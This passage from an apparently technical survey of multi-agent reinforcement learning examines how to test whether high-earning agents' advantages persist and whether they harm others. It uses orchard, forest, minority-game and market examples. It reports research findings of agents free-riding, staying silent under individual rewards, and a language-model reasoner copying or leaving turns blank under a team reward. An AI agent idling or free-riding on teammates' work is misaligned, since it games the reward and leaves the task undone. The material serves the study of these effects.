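How strongly learners specialize also depends on the learning rule. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) studies initially identical learners that forecast things like weather and traffic under changing conditions. Only the best forecaster in each round updates its beliefs. On an index from 0 (no specialization) to 1 (complete specialization), these learners scored above 0.30 without any reward for specializing, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. Standard multi-agent methods, including independent Q-learning, stayed below 0.20. An early win has more lasting effects when the losers learn nothing from the round than when every learner keeps learning, as ordinary independent learners do.

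#### Minority games

Physicists have studied a starker form of crowding in the minority game. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, and those that pick the less popular one win. In the usual version, each agent receives a few strategies at random at the start. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning options. In each round, the agent follows whichever of its strategies would have done best so far.

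Li, VanDeemen and Savit, in *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, simulated 51 to 201 agents for at least 10,000 rounds, using various rewards that depended on the size of the minority. When agents remember few past rounds relative to the size of the group, the wealthy agents are those whose two strategies are most alike. An agent with two very different strategies tends to switch at the same time as many others, which puts it in the majority, while an agent whose strategies agree doesn't switch with them and is in the minority about half the time.

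The rich agents in this game got their position from a random deal and keep it for the whole game, so a lasting difference can itself be due to luck. The variance split separates luck within an episode from differences that persist, but it does not measure whether those differences are deserved.

When memory is long relative to the size of the group, the agents do about as well as if they chose at random. Wealth is then spread more evenly, but there is usually less of it. Li and colleagues describe most agents in this case as "equally poor".

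Q-learners also take on different roles in the minority game. In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mixed them with agents that used the game's usual fixed strategies. The Q-learners all began with nearly the same estimates but split into clusters. Some made the same choices as one another, and others made the opposite choices. Another cluster followed recent trends, which helped keep either option from being underused for long but lowered that cluster's own rewards. Differences in role can therefore keep some agents' rewards low as well as keep others' high.

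Whether learners earn unequal rewards can depend on their learning rate and discount factor. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The two learners earned clearly different rewards only when these parameters were near the boundaries between regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and none. Elsewhere they earned nearly the same, so an inequality found with a single learning rate may disappear with a slightly different one.

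### Separate networks and a shared network

Whether agents can develop lasting differences depends partly on whether they share a neural network. Mao and Perrault compared the two arrangements in Cleanup, a game in which seven agents eat apples that grow only while someone keeps a river clean. In the first arrangement, each agent had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. Three agents became eaters, with 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. (These counts add up to far more than the 93 apples that the team averaged per episode, so they may cover several episodes or come from a better run.)

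If the seventh agent also ate nothing, the Gini of apples eaten is 0.57. But training rewarded every agent with the team's total, so the Gini of training rewards is 0. Someone who looked only at apples might conclude that the eaters were free-riding on the cleaners, but the cleaners learned to clean because it raised their own training reward.

When all seven agents used one adapter, each got almost the same number of apples, but the team averaged only 0.1 apples per episode. A single policy could not sustain both roles. In some training rounds, everyone happened to do something useful and the team reached about 55 apples, but it then fell back because no one did the other job.

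Agents with separate weights did not always settle into fixed roles. The outcome also depended on how they issued commands. In a third version, the agents had their own adapters but wrote commands freely instead of choosing from a menu of feasible actions. All seven ate apples, and the top eater changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault checked the division of roles in only one training run, so it is not clear how often fixed or rotating winners would recur.

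Designers who use a shared network often give each agent an identifying number as an extra input, which lets the network treat them differently. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agents' policies became fully symmetric when the researchers removed these numbers. Agents with identical policies can still earn different rewards in an episode because they start in different places. Shuffling the starting places should make their long-run average rewards equal, so any remaining inequality is luck.

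An exception arises when the environment assigns each copy its task. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a single policy trained on collective rewards assigns copies of itself to different jobs. In software projects, training reduced the share of copies hired as builders by 25.8 percentage points and raised the shares of leads and checkers by 11.5 and 13.5 points. These copies have the same weights but different assignments, so if their rewards differ, one should compare jobs before comparing agents.

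### Testing whether the ranks persist

The test begins by freezing the policies, so that the agents don't learn during the measurement. Each episode should then start in a new random environment, because an early lead can carry over if the environment does. The agents should also be shuffled among the starting positions, since an agent that always starts in a rich spot will look skilled.

The number of episodes matters because chance differences between agents' averages tend to shrink as episodes accumulate. If three winners are drawn at random in each episode of the worked example, the expected variance between agents is 81/T after T episodes. Even though no agent is better than the others, a fifth of the total variance seems to lie between agents after five episodes, and a hundredth after 100.

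Picking the top agents afterwards makes this worse. In ten random episodes, about two of the 30 agents can be expected to win three or more times and so earn at least 190, against an average of 130. It would be easy to invent an explanation for their success. The remedy is to choose the high earners using half of the episodes and measure their lead in the other half, where a lead due to luck will disappear.

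One can test all the ranks in the same way, by ranking the agents in each half and correlating the two rankings. The correlation will be close to 1 if the order persists and close to 0 if the order is luck. If only a few agents stand out and the rest are alike, the correlation may be low even though the top places never change. The variance between agents is a better guide in that case. To see how large this variance would be by chance, one can shuffle the agents' names within each episode and recalculate it, a thousand times over. If the real variance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the differences are lasting.

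Smaller advantages take more episodes to detect. If one agent truly averages 14 and another 12, and each varies by a standard deviation of 9 from episode to episode, it takes about 160 episodes before the difference of 2 is twice its standard error.

These results cover only one set of trained policies. To learn whether the environment tends to produce a few high earners, one has to retrain the whole group several times from different random starting weights and repeat the test for each group. Agent 7 in one run shares only its number with agent 7 in the next, so the runs should be compared by the size of the gap and the number of agents above it. If a few agents come out far ahead in every run but they are different ones each time, the environment creates the privileged role and chance in training determines which agents fill it. If agent 7 comes out ahead in every run, the cause is more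 likely the program, which may, for example, let agents move in a fixed order, giving some of them first pick of the fruit.

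## Testing what the high earner costs the others

When the same few agents keep earning the most, the next check is whether they do so by leaving the others worse off. In the forest-fire experiment, the other agents did not seem to suffer, so the researchers thought the high earners were not harming them. That is weak evidence, since a large total loss is hard to see when many agents share it.

### How a large loss can go unseen

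Ali (2018), in *Cooperative behavior in a spatial model of "commons"*, starts from a simple model of a shared resource. N agents each put in some effort xᵢ, such as hours of fishing, and their efforts add up to X. The total yield is

X(2 − X/N)

and each agent gets a share in proportion to its effort, so agent i earns

xᵢ(2 − X/N)

At low effort, the yield grows almost in proportion to X. It peaks at X = N, then falls because the agents wear the resource down, and reaches zero at X = 2N.

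Suppose 30 agents each put in an effort of 1. X is then 30, which gives the highest possible yield, and each agent earns 1. If one agent doubles its effort, X rises to 31 and each unit of effort earns 2 − 31/30 = 0.967. That agent now earns 1.93, a gain of 0.93, while the other 29 lose 0.033 each, or 0.97 in all. Its whole gain comes from the others, but each of them loses only about 3% of its income, and the group's total falls by 0.1%.

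Now suppose that each agent's reward varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3. To find out whether a neighbour is losing, one can run one set of episodes with the agent at double effort and another with it at ordinary effort, and compare the neighbour's averages. The number of episodes needed in each set is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the loss. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. With σ at 0.3 and δ at 0.033, n is about 1,270. With only 20 episodes in each set, the comparison would detect the loss about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm if there were no loss at all.

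Averaging over all 29 neighbours greatly reduces the number of episodes needed. If their rewards vary independently, about 44 episodes per set are enough. But neighbours often have good and bad episodes together, for instance when a large fire burns several of them. A correlation of 0.1 between any two neighbours' rewards raises the number to about 170, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 660. Using the same random seeds in both sets, so that the same trees catch fire at the same times, removes some of this shared noise.

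A report of no harm should therefore include the largest loss the data cannot rule out. With 20 episodes per set and one neighbour, the margin of error is about 0.19. If all 29 neighbours had lost that much, their total loss would be 5.4, nearly three times what the high earner makes.

### Removing the high earner

The most direct test is to rerun the environment without the high earner. In Ali's model, the other 29 agents then put in a total effort of 29, and each earns 2 − 29/30 = 1.033. They each earned 0.967 with the high earner present, so its presence reduces their earnings by 0.067 each. Together they lose 1.93, which equals the high earner's income.

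The high earner would cause half of this loss even with ordinary effort, since removing an ordinary agent from the original 30 would also have raised the income of each of the others by 0.033. A removal test therefore includes the loss that any additional agent would cause.

That cost can be large when the group is close to the limit of what the resource can support. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained groups of one to seven independent learners in Commons Harvest, an orchard game in which a patch never recovers once the agents have taken its last apple. Groups of two to four kept the orchard going in all five training runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. If a researcher removed one agent from a group of five and retrained the rest, the remaining four might well keep the orchard going, and the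 removed agent would seem to have caused the collapse, whichever one it was.

Removing an agent can also leave a necessary job undone. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removal with replacement in teams of language models. Some teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and assembles the answer. Removing agents, one by one or several at a time, made a few indispensable roles such as the orchestrator seem to account for most of the team's success. Replacing an agent's language model while keeping its role spread the measured importance much more widely. In a planning task based on Minecraft, teams with an orchestrator scored 0.58 under removal and 0.93 under replacement, on a scale where 1 means all agents matter equally.

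The remaining agents may also cope badly with a situation they never met in training. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe one region of a medical image, and another agent combines their descriptions into a report. Leaving out one description changed the report's score by an amount that depended partly on how well the combining agent handled the unfamiliar input. In the forest, agents that have always trained alongside a high earner may do badly for a while after it is removed, even if it was taking their fruit.

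Asking a language model to judge what would have happened without the agent can be an unreliable substitute for the rerun. Lu and colleagues found that such judgements disagreed with the actual outcome in 30% to 52% of cases in the planning task. In most of these errors, the model predicted success but the reduced team failed.

### Replacing it with a typical agent

A replacement test keeps the number of agents the same. If an agent with an effort of 1 takes the high earner's place in Ali's model, the others go back to earning 1. The measured loss of 0.033 for each of them therefore comes only from the high earner's extra effort. In the forest, one could copy the policy of an agent with a middling reward into the high earner's starting position, then repeat the test with several other middling agents in case the first is unusual.

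The result depends on which behaviour counts as typical. If most of the group already over-uses the resource, the replacement probably will too, and the others' rewards will hardly change. Repeating the test with a deliberately restrained replacement would show how much the common behaviour lowers the others' rewards.

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight language models each run a company in a simulated market for 500 days. They then did a replacement test for each model, rerunning the market with a fixed set of business rules in charge of its company. The other seven models kept their companies, and the random seeds stayed the same. Compared with the fixed rules, two models raised their own company's result by similar amounts but had opposite effects on their rivals. The table gives these differences in thousands of dollars, averaged over three seeds.

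| Model | Effect on its own result | Effect on its seven rivals together | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |

Judged by its own gain, Sol did slightly better than Astra. But its rivals lost more than it gained, while Astra's rivals did better with it than with the fixed rules. (The companies together still lost money in every market with all eight models, so Astra made the total loss smaller.)

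Sol also harmed its rivals very unevenly. Claude Sonnet 5 alone did $196,000 worse when it competed with Sol, which is close to the net loss of all seven rivals. The average loss was only about $32,000 per rival. It is therefore worth reporting the effect on each rival as well as the average, even though the separate figures are noisier.

The estimated effects were very noisy here. Of the 56 pairings of a model with a rival it might affect, only four had an average effect larger than its standard deviation over five comparisons. Even Sol's effect on the whole market was negative in only two of the three seeds. The choice of baseline mattered less. When Yan and colleagues replaced each model with a policy that never changed its initial settings, the effect on the whole market kept its sign for seven of the eight models, though they tried this with only one seed.

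Part of a rival's loss may come from its own reaction to the high earner. Sonnet, for example, spent more on product development and innovation when Sol was in the market. Learning agents can also react, so the result depends on whether one freezes the other agents' policies during the test or retrains them. Freezing them shows the immediate effect of removing the high earner. Retraining shows where the group ends up, but it can hide the harm if another agent takes over the vacant role, as in the market entry game, where another player enters when one leaves. If the high earner lowers the others' rewards when their policies are frozen but not after retraining, the role itself harms them, largely regardless of which agent fills it.

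### Difference rewards

The difference reward, a training method mentioned earlier, turns the removal test into a formula. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines it as

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z is what all the agents do, G is the total reward of the group, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early form of it as the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

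*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives a version closer to the replacement test, in which a default action replaces the agent's actual one. It notes that the default can be hard to choose, and that the calculation needs either the full reward function or a simulator that can be reset. A simulated forest can serve as that simulator. The number of reward evaluations grows with the group. For K agents, *Look Back* (2026) counts one actual evaluation and K hypothetical ones, which makes 31 for the 30 agents in the forest.

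The difference reward has a serious flaw as a test of harm, because the total includes the agent's own reward. In Ali's model, the high earner earns 1.93 and the others lose 1.93, so the group earns 29.97 with or without the high earner, whose difference reward is therefore zero. Yan and colleagues split the difference reward into the agent's own reward and the change in everyone else's. The second part is a better test of harm.

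Changing one agent at a time can also miss harm that two agents do together. Suppose a tree bears 10 fruits, and two roaming agents reach it before a nearby forager does. Either of the two can clear the tree alone, so the forager gets nothing if only one is removed and all 10 fruits if both are. When several agents earn far more than the rest, it is therefore worth removing them as a group as well as one at a time.

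### Varying how many agents use the strategy

A strategy that does little harm when three agents use it may be ruinous when fifteen do. The table shows what happens in Ali's model as more of the 30 agents double their effort.

| Agents that double | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 29.97 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 29.7 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
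| 30 | 0 | – | 0 |

If k agents double their effort, the total reward falls by k²/30. Raising k from 3 to 15 therefore multiplies the loss by 25, from 0.3 to 7.5. At 15, the agents that doubled earn 1 each, the same as if nobody had doubled, and the others earn half of that. But an agent still gains by doubling as long as fewer than 28 others do, so if the agents learn to pursue their own reward, more than 15 would double.

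A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots this kind of result. It has one line for each of two strategies. Each line shows how the average reward of an agent with that strategy changes with the number of other agents who use a chosen one of the two. In Ali's model, if k of the others double their effort, an agent that does not double earns 1 − k/30 and one that does earns 2(29 − k)/30.

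The gap between the lines shows what an agent gains by switching, and the slopes show the harm to others. Each additional agent that doubles lowers an ordinary agent's reward by 0.033 and another doubler's by 0.067. If both lines were flat, doubling would not harm the others, however large the gap.

One could draw the diagram for the forest by copying a high earner's policy into 1, 3, 5 or more of the 30 agents, giving the rest a typical policy, and measuring the average reward of each group. The weakness of this test is that the high earner learned its policy among neighbours that mostly behaved differently. With 15 copies in the forest, all 15 face conditions they never trained for, and they might do better after more training.

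The number of selfish agents needed to do serious damage also depends on the layout. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew Schelling diagrams for several versions of Commons Harvest, mixing agents trained on a shared reward with selfish agents trained only on their own. In an open orchard, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' rewards because it usually took the last apple in a patch. When the apples were in two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much damage, because a lone one that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

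If the agents differ in type, a single pair of lines can hide who bears the loss. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), some agents get more reward for an apple than others, so the diagrams show each type's rewards separately.

Diagrams can also show that a designer's expectations were wrong. Willis and colleagues tested a game in which mushrooms of some colours reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the group. Over 225 episodes for each mix of policies, the group's total was highest with one selfish agent among the five, even though the game had looked like a conflict between private and common interest. Agents also generally earned more for themselves with the cooperative policy, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A high earner that seems selfish by design may therefore benefit the group.

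### How strongly the environment rewards harm

The self-interest level measures how much an environment tempts agents to gain at the others' expense. Willis and colleagues let each of n agents keep a proportion s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i's reward after this exchange is

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. It lies between 1/n, where everyone gets an equal share of the total, and 1, where agents cooperate without any exchange.

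In Ali's model, an agent that doubles its effort raises its own reward by 0.93 and lowers each other agent's reward by 0.033. If agents keep a share s of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others, the agent no longer gains from doubling its effort when 0.93s < 0.033(1 − s), or s < 1/29. An equal split among 30 agents gives s = 1/30, so the incentive disappears only if the agents split their rewards almost equally.

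For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They started with agents that had learned to be selfish and lowered s in steps until the group's total reward was no longer clearly worse than the best they measured. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the total averaged 295 at s = 0.33, with large differences between runs, and 540 at s = 0.29, so they put the level between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, an agent weights its own reward about two and a half times as much as each neighbour's. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29.

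These figures describe the environment, not any particular agent. Where the level is low, harming others brings high rewards, so there is more reason to suspect a high earner before testing it. The level does not show which agents harmed others, or whether any did.

### Measuring damage to the structure

Rewards can stay high for a while as agents use up the resource that produces them. An agent that strips its trees near the end of an episode may not reduce anyone else's rewards, because the environment resets before the fruit would have grown back. If the environment did not reset, the same behaviour would leave less fruit for the others later. So the state of the resource needs to be measured separately from the rewards.

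*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) calls harm that builds up in the environment a "stateful externality". In its simulation, a Q-learning agent can reach its goal by a fast route that pollutes, a slower route that pollutes less, or a detour that is worse for the agent but reduces existing pollution. Because the agent's reward does not include pollution, the simulation records the final pollution level separately from group welfare.

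The simplest measure in an orchard is the number of apples left on the trees. Guo, Shi and colleagues used it in their study of Commons Harvest, but they point out that it can mislead, because the trees also stay full if agents are so unselfish that they hardly pick anything. A high count is therefore a good sign only if the agents are also eating well.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how long the orchard lasted by recording the step at which the agents ate the last apple. They gave teams of five language-model agents up to 400 steps in an orchard with hidden rules about which apples were valuable and how fast they grew back. When all five agents used the same model, none of the eight models tested kept the orchard alive to the end, but the team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept it productive for much longer than the others.

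The researchers then put one Opus agent together with four other models. The group stripped the orchard about as quickly as the other models did on their own, and the Opus agent's reward fell to the level of its neighbours. It had begun by leaving apples to regrow, but it soon wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Someone looking for a high earner in this group would have found rather similar rewards, even though the orchard was empty. Replacing any one of the four would probably not have shown much either, since the remaining three could still strip the trees.

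The measure should also be local, because damage by a few agents may not show up in the chessboard score for the whole forest. It would be more sensitive to compare the state of the cells a high earner visits when that agent is present and when it is absent.

### Exclusion in the orchard experiment of 2017

Perolat and colleagues built a simulated orchard where all of these issues came up, and their results show why one measure is not enough. At each step, a picked apple has a 10% chance of growing back if there are five or more other apples within two cells, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. An empty spot therefore refills after about 10 steps on average in a full patch, and after about 100 in a nearly bare one.

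Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit has no direct effect on either agent's reward, but the target loses time in which it could have been eating, and the shooter spends time aiming. Perolat and colleagues followed four measures over training:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of their rewards.
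- Sustainability is the average time in the episode at which agents collect apples, which is early if they strip the orchard at once.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out.

At first the agents wandered at random and found plenty of apples. They soon learned that firing the beam brought no benefit, so peace rose. The collapse described earlier began after about 900 episodes, when efficiency and sustainability plunged. From about 1,500 episodes on, both recovered and eventually slightly passed their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to put rivals in time-out when apples were scarce, and later even when they were not. With fewer agents active, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the orchard ended up much less sustainable.

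#### A high earner that held a territory

In another experiment only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, harvested there without exhausting the trees, and earned more than they did. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining orchard.

It is not clear that the armed agent harmed the other eleven. It shut them out of its territory, but they would probably have stripped that too. Perolat and colleagues' Schelling diagram for late in training shows that when more than five agents do not fire, switching another agent from firing to not firing lowers the average reward of those that don't fire. This suggests that the eleven were better off with the armed agent than they would have been with a twelfth unarmed one in its place. The armed agent earned more by excluding them, but it also kept the number of active harvesters down.

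Other armed agents, by contrast, gained when one of them stopped firing. Early in training, the same switch had lowered everyone's reward. So the externality of a strategy can be positive or negative, depending on how many agents use it, which other agent is affected and the stage of training. The diagram from late in training also shows that firing always earned an agent more reward than not firing, so self-interested agents would all end up firing. The group's average reward, however, was highest when seven agents did not fire.

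#### How walls made rewards unequal

A further set of experiments compared four maps on which all the agents could fire. Rewards became much more unequal where walls divided the orchard into regions with a single entrance each, because one agent could guard a region. The first agent to learn this could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples. Being first gave no lasting advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

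The same behaviour could therefore make the harvest both more sustainable and less equal. A designer who punished every increase in the Gini coefficient might remove the territories and bring back the collapse. Checking only the state of the trees would also be a mistake, because the designer would not notice if a single agent was eating most of the apples.

### When aggression is costly and when it protects

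An agent can also hurt the others by attacking them. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) uses a harsher orchard, in which the shooter loses 1 unit of reward for firing and the target loses 50 if hit. The agents were linked in networks and received extra reward when certain linked agents did well. In one network of five, three agents formed a triangle and were rewarded for one another's harvests, while the other two were outside it.

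The two outsiders gathered more apples than the members of the triangle and fired more often. The experiment doesn't establish that the firing caused their lead, because the outsiders also had no stake in anyone else's harvest. That gave them less reason to leave apples on the trees, which could account for some or all of the difference.

Within the triangle, one agent typically fired about three times as often as its two allies, which somewhat reduced its own reward. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment of agents that were depleting the apples. In networks where agents cared about all their direct neighbours, the best-connected agents usually ended up among the most aggressive and gathered the least. So an agent that fires often may be exploiting the others or protecting them.

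Even the same position in a network could lead to different behaviour. In a star network, where one hub is linked to four outer agents, the hub learned to punish over-harvesting in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, and the group's total reward was the lowest of all the networks.

A variant of the replacement test can distinguish exploitation from protection, which counting shots cannot. An experimenter would disable one agent's beam, leave the rest of its policy unchanged, and measure the others' rewards and the state of the orchard. If both improve, the agent's firing was doing harm. If the others' rewards fall and the trees thin out, the firing was protecting them, however much the agent itself earned.

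## Checking who maintains the shared structure

A high earner can free-ride and still pass a replacement test if the typical agent that replaces it does just as little work. Whether an agent free-rides depends on what it contributes, so one has to measure each agent's contribution separately from any agent's reward.

### Counting the work

The accounting takes four steps:

1. List the actions that keep the structure up. In the forest this is cutting trees, and on a farm it might be watering, weeding and sowing.
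2. Count these actions for each agent over many episodes.
3. Weigh each action by its effect. A cut that reopens an overgrown gap counts. Cutting down a tree that already stood alone does not, because it costs the group fruit and protects hardly anyone.
4. Compare each agent's share of the upkeep with its share of the benefit.

To estimate the benefit, one can rerun the environment with cutting disabled, so that the gaps fill in, and record how much reward each agent loses. The table shows invented results for three agents.

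| Agent | Cuts | Cuts that reopened a gap | Share of upkeep | Reward lost if the gaps fill | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 50% | 10 | 25% |
| B | 50 | 15 | 25% | 10 | 25% |
| C | 20 | 15 | 25% | 20 | 50% |

B made the most cuts, but 35 of its 50 were needless. Both columns of cuts are needed to see that B is wasteful rather than idle. C did as much useful work as B but got twice the benefit. If upkeep should be proportional to benefit, B made exactly its share of the 60 useful cuts, while C made only 15 of the 30 it owed. If each agent owes 20, B and C both fall short by 5.

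*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, defining free-riding as contributing less effort than would be best for the group. If the five foragers in the earlier example each did only half of their share of the gap-clearing, all five would be free-riders by this standard, even though none would be exploiting the others. Judging a single high earner requires comparing it with the others.

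Some useful cuts save more trees than others. If each tree catches fire with a small chance p per step, a clump of s trees loses about p × s² trees per step, because any of the s trees can start a fire that burns all of them. An overgrown gap on the chessboard makes a clump of five, which loses about 25p trees per step. Reopening the gap leaves four separate trees, which lose 4p, so the cut saves about 21p.

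Now suppose two diagonally adjacent gaps are overgrown, joining eight trees into one clump with a loss of 64p. Reopening one gap leaves a clump of five and two single trees, with a loss of 27p. Reopening the other reduces the loss to 6p. The agent that cuts first saves 37p and the one that cuts second saves 21p, although they did the same work. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders, so each agent is credited with 29p.

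### The berry-planting game

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which planting and eating are separate actions. It trained 24 independent learners in a field of 685 berry plants. Each episode starts with 137 plants of each of five colours, all with unripe berries. An agent can eat a ripe berry or replant an unripe one in another colour. Replanting takes time it could have spent eating. But berries ripen faster when more plants in the field have the same colour, so everyone can eat more from a field of one colour.

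To see whether the agents would do the planting, the researchers compared fields that started with a mix of colours to fields that started with just one. When all the agents preferred the same colour and the field started entirely in that colour, they harvested as much as the environment allows. When the same kind of group started with a mixed field, it harvested less, even though its members agreed on which colour to plant. The agents stopped adding to the dominant colour once it covered about 58% of the field, or roughly 400 plants. More planting would have benefited all of them, but each did better by harvesting and leaving the planting to others.

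Different colour preferences lowered rewards only when there was planting to do. In another comparison, the 24 agents were split into four equal groups, each earning 2 per berry instead of 1 for its own favourite colour. In a uniform field, they did not replant and again harvested the maximum. In a mixed field, they replanted in competing colours and had the lowest rewards of all.

Köster and colleagues attribute the halt at 58% to free-riding, but short-sightedness could also contribute. They used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, and an episode lasts 8,000 steps. Even an agent alone in the field might therefore stop planting early. Retraining the group on its total reward would help separate the two explanations. The agents should then plant beyond 58% if free-riding is the cause, but still stop at about the same point if short-sightedness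 is.

The results also don't identify any free-riders. Köster and colleagues suggest that a free-rider in this game is an agent that eats berries but never plants any. They report planting only for the whole population and for groups with the same taste, so the 24 agents may all have stopped planting at the same point, or a few may have planted while the rest ate.

The game shows why effects matter more than raw counts. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, the total amount of planting kept falling while red, the largest group's colour, spread. The researchers interpreted this as agents overwriting one another's work less. The blue group and later the yellow group learned to plant red, against their own preference. Someone looking only at the raw count could conclude that effort was declining when, on this interpretation, less of it was being wasted. A better measure of contribution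 is therefore how often an agent plants the currently most common colour, which the researchers also tracked.

### Silence under individual rewards

Sharing information can be upkeep too. In *s3* (November 2026), Jha, Faria and colleagues trained swarms of four copies of a small language model. Each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the swarm succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Agents can learn each other's numbers only through messages, so each agent's contribution is easy to identify by checking whether it sends its own number.

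The researchers compared a team reward, which every agent gets when the swarm succeeds, with an individual reward, which an agent gets only when its own list is correct. Training raised the success rate from about 2% to 93% with the team reward and to 13% with individual rewards. With the team reward, about 80% of swarms settled on a routine in which each agent broadcasts its number once. With individual rewards, the least active agent sent nothing in 85% of swarms, and the second least active sent nothing in 39%. The Gini coefficient of messages sent fell from 0.30 to 0.04 with the team reward and rose to 0.45 with individual rewards.

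Sending its number doesn't help an agent complete its own list. If three agents send theirs and the fourth stays silent, only the silent agent can know all four. Late in training with individual rewards, silent agents were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. On the same problems, swarms with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than swarms without one. So the silent agents earned more than their teammates by contributing less, which is the pattern one would expect from free-riding.

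The agents that never sent a message don't seem to have planned to stay silent. Near the end of training, their reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns and included a plan to send their number in 47%. Often, a teammate's message interrupted them before they had sent anything, and they turned to their inbox instead. Of the agents interrupted in their first turn, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. Perhaps training on individual rewards failed to correct this distraction because it harmed only their teammates.

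Individual rewards do not always stop agents from communicating. In a second task, agents searched a maze, and any of them could find the exit alone. Swarms with individual rewards did about as well there as those with a team reward. These agents had begun with demonstrations that included messages, so they didn't have to discover the benefit of communication. The forest probably lies between the two tasks, because a gap protects both the agent that clears it and its neighbours. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact percentages may vary from run to run.

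### Idling under a team reward

A team reward removes the advantage of withholding information, but it also rewards an agent for its teammates' work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a team of language models in which a planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and a reasoner carries them out. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the final answer. During training, the reasoner began to leave its turns blank or to summarize and copy what the planner had written, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

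The researchers hid each step from the model and measured how much its predictions for the next step changed. If hiding a step makes no difference, the step contributed nothing to what followed. The reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Counting turns would not have revealed this decline, because the reasoner still took its turns.

The team's score gives much weaker evidence. On 500 problems, the trained team solved 74.4% and the untrained one 75.0%, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

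The training formula was part of the cause, because it divided the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both end in a correct answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one. Other things being equal, training therefore reinforces a turn in the short conversation three times as strongly. Blank or copied turns tended to make conversations shorter. Removing the division only partly fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded steps for their influence and let the reasoner discard its earlier work and restart, and the full method reached 78.6%.

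The reasoner and the planner share weights and differ only in their instructions, so laziness here is a property of the role. The reasoner fits the definition of a free-rider, but it earned no more than the planner because they shared the reward.

Another remedy is the difference reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a similar pair, a thinker and a solver, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They credited the thinker with the team's score minus the score of the solver working alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the same 500-problem test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems.

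In some pairings, the solver did better alone than with the thinker's help. Making an idle thinker work in such a team would lower the score. Before calling an idle agent a free-rider, one should therefore check that its work would have helped.

### Specialists and free-riders

An agent that does no upkeep may be living off those who do, or it may be contributing in another way, such as by finding new sources of food. We can't tell which by counting only one kind of work.

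The software teams in *Avalon-M1* show that a single count of contributions can mislead. As training went on, the copies of the model more often worked under a lead engineer, who made about twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists. The lead spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The share of teams in which at least one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The reviewers might look like free-riders in a count of lines of code, as might the lead in a count of messages and reviews.

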